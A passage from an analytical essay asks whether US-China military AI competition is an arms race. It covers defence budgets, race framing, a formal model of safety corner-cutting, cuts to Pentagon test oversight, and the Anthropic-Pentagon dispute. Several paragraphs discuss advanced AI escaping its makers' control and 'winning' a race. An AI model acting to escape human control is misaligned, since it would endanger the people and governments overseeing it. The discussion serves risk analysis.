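But Wallace wrote about outlays, not budget requests. Congress began fiscal 2027 with a stopgap law that freezes spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Senate's $1.07 trillion draft is about a quarter larger than the Pentagon's regular funding request for 2026. Including 2026's one-off reconciliation money in the comparison reduces the increase to about 12 percent before inflation. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expects a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*), which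 would be about level with 2026.

Even money Congress has granted can take years to spend. Almost a year after Congress passed its 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share of the funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

China's published defence budget has grown by around 7 percent a year since 2022, while Chinese consumer prices have hardly risen. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which includes spending that the official budget leaves out, estimated China's total at $314 billion in 2024, a real increase of 7 percent. That is faster than Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Hidden spending makes the total uncertain, but it affects the growth rate only if it is growing faster or slower than the rest. Figures for Chinese military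 AI are older and rougher. CSET's study of PLA contracts from 2020 put spending at more than $1.6 billion a year.

Wallace's condition about causes is also in doubt. The Senate committee names China first among four adversaries, but it also says that American operations in 2026 exposed how thin US munitions stocks were. Its draft includes $47.2 billion for munitions, more than seven times the amount for drones. Some of the American increase is therefore a response to a war in the Middle East.

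In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre still disputed that there was a spending race. According to the programme's summary, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that "what matters most is not actually getting the technology first" but working out how to use it, as armies had to do with tanks.

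### Have countries raced against threats that did not exist?

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl focus less on definitions than on warning against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a military build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment" (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). A country can make this mistake without being in an arms race, and some arms races may be sensible.

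Belfield and Ruhl's main example is the missile gap. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for a rapid American programme. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, compared with about forty American ones. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the programme sped up the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

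Belfield and Ruhl also discuss the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who built it joined the effort because they feared Germany would build one, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew then, so the example supports good intelligence more than it supports holding back. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely.

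AI makes such errors easier. Satellite photographs helped to expose the missile gap as a myth, but they cannot show how good an algorithm is. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's aircraft but may not find out whose swarming software is better until they fight. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake AI advances fairly easily and that rivals may then spend heavily to copy something that does not work.

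In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl advised checking warnings of an "AI gap" with China, and thought some were overblown given American strength in chips, research and talent. Their advice has held up better than their reassurance, because the American lead in models has since narrowed.

### Does talking about a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. The risks they discuss include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. If officials assume that the other side will never slow down, they have little reason to propose a mutual slowdown.

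Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, take this further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each government treats the other's investment as proof that the race is on. They cite the White House's AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", and Hegseth's statement that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins".

Neither paper measures how much the language changes policy, which would be hard to do. The Trump administration might well have cut AI regulation even without a Chinese rival to point to. Arbel and Tokson seem to allow for this when they say the race may give AI companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

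Arbel and Tokson also argue that a race needs a finish line, which AI does not have. Whoever gets ahead often helps the others catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads can last for decades in fields such as stealth aircraft and chip-making machinery, which depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Military AI partly depends on these too. Its software spreads quickly, but a force that has learned to use thousands of drones together has an advantage that is harder to copy.

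### Does going faster help the winner?

In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off arming whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither armed. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI has this structure. She wrote in Time in 2023 that one side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

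Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint before somebody clumsier does, which may drown them all. If the ice is thin enough, sprinting is a mistake even for a selfish person, and even if others are already running. Whether it is a mistake in practice depends on factors that Grace lists and nobody knows well, including how much safer a slower pace would be and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

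Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when the incentives don't reward it. This is her answer to the usual objection that companies and governments are plainly racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before enemy cities do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that if AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of a great-power war and of its makers losing control of it.

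These arguments are about AI that might escape human control. They do not easily apply to software that finds submarines in sonar data, because the first navy to get a working version does gain some advantage. But the two kinds of AI are not fully separate, since the Pentagon now buys general-purpose models from the same companies that are trying to build far more capable ones.

### The case for the label

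People who call the competition an arms race can fairly object that Wallace's test measures the wrong thing. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in the number of weapons from races in their quality, in which each side keeps replacing its weapons with better ones. A race in quality need not raise budgets much, so a test based on spending could miss it. Scharre himself notes that some scholars set no numerical threshold at all, and that biologists use "arms race" for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other. He finds that broader sense useful for describing one danger, a competition to make military decisions ever faster.

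Replicator and the PLA's interest in finding American submarines are also fairly strong evidence that each side reacts to the other. The budget figures are irrelevant to someone who defines an arms race by action and reaction.

A country can also lose a great deal by falling behind. In Scharre's own historical example, the early industrialisers and their European neighbours occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land by 1914. Dodge and Hochberg, writing in 2026 for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, agree with Roff that AI is an enabling technology and not a class of weapons. But they draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that arms control that counts and caps weapons will not work on AI, and that a general slowdown would help China because China is behind.

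### Facts, words or the effects of words?

Much of the dispute is about words, and whether a person accepts the label "arms race" is a poor guide to which policy they support. Hegseth uses race language to argue for speed. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, also accepted the label, but wanted researchers to manage the race through informal diplomacy that could help prepare for arms control. Dodge and Hochberg deny that AI is a weapon but still want to stay ahead. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, called the label "both wrong and counterproductive", yet thought outpacing rivals in military AI was worth the investment. They also backed the Commission's proposal for talks with China and Russia.

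The most important factual disagreement is whether China would hold back if the United States did. Those who doubt it see little harm in the word "race", while those who think it possible worry that the word will stop anyone from trying restraint. Budget figures cannot settle this question. The talks between Trump and Xi are the closest thing to a test, but they have only just begun.

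## Does racing make military AI less safe?

Racing could make military AI less safe in two ways. A military that fears a rival may field a system before testing it properly, and one that wants to act faster than its enemy may automate decisions that people used to make. Both dangers are plausible, and the Pentagon's leaders now argue openly that moving too slowly is the greater risk. The evidence that such haste has caused accidents is much weaker.

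### Shorter testing and faster combat

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but takes both dangers seriously. He worries about testing because machine learning systems are hard to check even without a deadline. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that engineers could verify deep neural networks with existing methods. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020.

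Faster combat is dangerous even if every system passes its tests. Robert Work, later the Commission's vice chair, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than American officers could, "even if they're bad". If each side automates more to keep up, in what Scharre calls an "arms race in speed", neither gains a lasting advantage and both find it harder to limit or stop the fighting.

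He draws a comparison with financial markets, where trading programs react to each other in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A crash like that comes from how the programs interact and doesn't require any one of them to malfunction. Armies face the same difficulty because nobody can test a weapon in peacetime against the software an enemy will use in war.

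Financial regulators use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far too quickly. The Commission's "escalation tripwires" would do something similar for weapons. But no one can stop rival armies all at once, as a regulator can stop traders, and an army that pauses alone may be destroyed. Missile strikes also can't be undone, unlike the thousands of trades that exchanges cancelled after the 2010 crash.

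### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI can end up taking large risks, even if they would all prefer to be careful.

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

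Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the other team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*. Above that level, the other team does better by overtaking, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

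| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The same formula holds with more than two teams, because only the gap between the top two matters. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and less enmity makes any race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster can be more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas put the chance of disaster at one half if neither team knows either capability, and at two thirds if both teams know both.

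Most weapons fit these assumptions badly. In the model, whoever finishes first takes everything, but the second navy to get software that finds submarines still benefits from it. Safety work does not always set a military back in the race either, since a weapon that fails in combat gives its owner no advantage. A disaster in the model hurts both sides equally, but a faulty weapon often kills its operators, so an army has a selfish reason to test it. The model is more useful for thinking about an automated system that might start a nuclear war, or about the race among companies to build AI far beyond human ability.

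People who worry about falling behind can also cite the model, because a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, though it might not choose to be.

### The V-22 and Patriot accidents

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off like a helicopter, is a well-documented example of shortened testing outside AI. A rotorcraft that descends too fast can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed this way, killing 19 service members.

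The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the programme that winter. According to its report, *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the original plan called for flying 103 test conditions to explore the aircraft's handling, including in vortex ring state. Managers cut that to 49 to save money and time, and crews flew only 33 of those, skipping 16 at low speeds and high weights. Scharre quotes the programme manager as admitting that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

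The pressure in this case came from budgets and deadlines, not from a foreign rival. GAO thought the problem was widespread, because a programme that failed a test might lose its funding, so managers had a reason to postpone difficult tests. Fear of China could add to that pressure, but armed forces evidently skip tests even without it.

Two accidents in 2003 more closely match the worry about speed. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews had very little time to check. But Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, and it had been in service for years.

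None of these accidents shows that fear of a rival led a government to rush military AI into service with fatal results. Such a link would be hard to prove even if it existed, because armed forces keep many investigations secret and an accident usually has several causes, of which shortened testing would be only one.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The evidence about policy is better. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

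Hegseth does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what its makers intend. If he meant that, he was accepting some unintended behaviour in exchange for speed. But the surrounding passage is about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he may partly have meant agreement among its offices.

His position on testing is also slightly ambiguous. He told officials to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, but read literally, the instruction could mean removing whatever holds up testing.

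The practical orders are clearer:

- The Pentagon should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and should treat this as a main criterion when buying them.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons, but that is department policy, so the board's power might extend to it.
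- Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy and update their systems. The unclassified memo sets no comparable measure of how often those systems fail.

In the memo, Defence Secretary Hegseth gives the race as his reason for accepting more risk, as critics of race framing predicted. He also writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader uses its lead to be more careful, but Hegseth wants to extend the US lead. Officials may carry out his instructions cautiously, though, and the memo does not show which tests they have shortened.

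### Cuts to the operational test office

Hegseth had already shrunk the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees realistic testing of major weapons. In May 2025 he ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Military Times (2025) reported. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said the functions he was removing were redundant and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

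Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, warned that the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. At the time the office was following more than 230 weapon systems.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track, although Congress had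 given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

These figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't measure how well the Pentagon tests AI. The armed services also run their own tests. Still, software that learns from data needs new test methods, and the independent office now has fewer people to develop them or to notice when a service skips a step. As with the V-22, the stated reasons for the staff reduction were mostly cost and bureaucracy.

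### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also required officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused, and its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but objected to them mainly because, he wrote, today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

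Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. He also said officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to force it to remove its restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that its model was essential.

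Courts have disagreed about the supply-chain risk label that Hegseth applied to Anthropic. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August 2026. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label by two votes to one in a parallel case, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

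Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, support a rehearing. They argue that the September ruling applies nationwide, because Congress gave this court sole jurisdiction over such designations, and that it threatens every defence contractor, according to Vincent's October 2026 report in DefenseScoop.

The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. It had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by the end of August, but so many systems contained them that the removal took until about October, according to a South Korean news report relaying the BBC (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

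The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its forces use lawful tools. Directive 3000.09 would still require tests of any autonomous weapon built on a commercial model. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and said that, to his knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed its adoption of Claude. That suggests the dispute was more about future uses than about a weapon already waiting for approval.

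A company usually knows the weaknesses of its own model better than its customers do. If suppliers conclude that admitting a weakness puts their contracts at risk, the Pentagon's testers will lose a useful source of warnings.

### What PLA writers say about unreliable AI

Chinese military experts have similar worries. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a CSET study. Many of the experts doubted that the PLA could yet trust AI systems, and they described problems with data, networks, testing and defences against hacking. The PLA has little combat data because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of such data as an American advantage.

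Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. Scharre cites Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, who wrote in 2016 about AI changing the rules of war.

Journal articles don't reliably show what the PLA does. An officer who calls AI unreliable may be asking for a bigger research budget, and China has no public counterpart to GAO's reports on weapons testing. The Commission predicted that China and Russia would field AI after less rigorous testing than American systems undergo. That may be correct, but the PLA's procurement notices don't settle the question, because their short deadlines could reflect either haste or just small experiments.

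The PLA's hope that decision-support software will make up for weak officers is worrying, because inexperienced officers are probably less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

### The case for moving faster

Commanders want weapons that work, which is a serious objection to the idea that racing armies will ignore safety. Scharre points out that military specifications often make equipment sturdier than its commercial equivalents, even if it performs somewhat worse as a result. But commanders have less incentive to prevent rare failures, which a few successful demonstrations won't reveal, and escalation, which may harm people far from the unit that wanted the weapon.

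Many people who work with the Pentagon would also dispute the idea that it moves too fast. Replicator missed its target, and armed forces often adopt information technology years after private companies do. Scharre answers that a slow organisation can still rush the wrong step. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". The programme still took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

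Delay can also kill people. In February 2005 US Marines in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007. In Ukraine both sides keep changing their jamming and drone software, so a version that takes a year to test may no longer work by the time it is approved. Hegseth's judgment that slowness is the bigger risk could be right for that kind of system. It is much harder to defend for a system whose failure might start a war, but his memo applies the same rule to "all components".

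### Remedies short of a ban

Scharre considers better TEVV the most important thing the Pentagon could do in the near term. It doesn't depend on trusting China, and it makes the weapons more effective. The Commission concluded that AI would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". In 2021 Hicks ordered a testing framework that would keep monitoring systems after they entered service, which suits software that changes every few weeks. Hegseth has since told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, so it is unclear how much of hers remains. Congress could help by funding more staff for the operational test office.

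Testing alone won't keep people in control of a faster war, so Scharre also recommends training, doctrine and screen designs that let officers understand and stop what their machines are doing. Limits on automatic retaliation would work best if both sides adopted them. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after Shenzhen could be a start if the two governments put it in writing.

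Governments could also tell each other more about how they test. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing too much about capabilities can be dangerous, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Sharing test procedures doesn't carry the same danger, and it could reassure a rival that nobody is about to field a system recklessly. Scharre thinks spending on test ranges and safety research would be more convincing than statements, because it costs money. By the same reasoning, Chinese officials who read about the cuts to the test office may conclude that the United States is willing to field less-tested weapons.

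Scharre also advises governments to stop claiming that they are in an AI arms race, because a rival may take the claim as a reason to hurry. This advice is hard for officials to follow because they often talk about a race to get their own bureaucracy moving. Hegseth's memo, which refers to "the AI arms race", was addressed to his own commanders, but anyone in Beijing can read it too.
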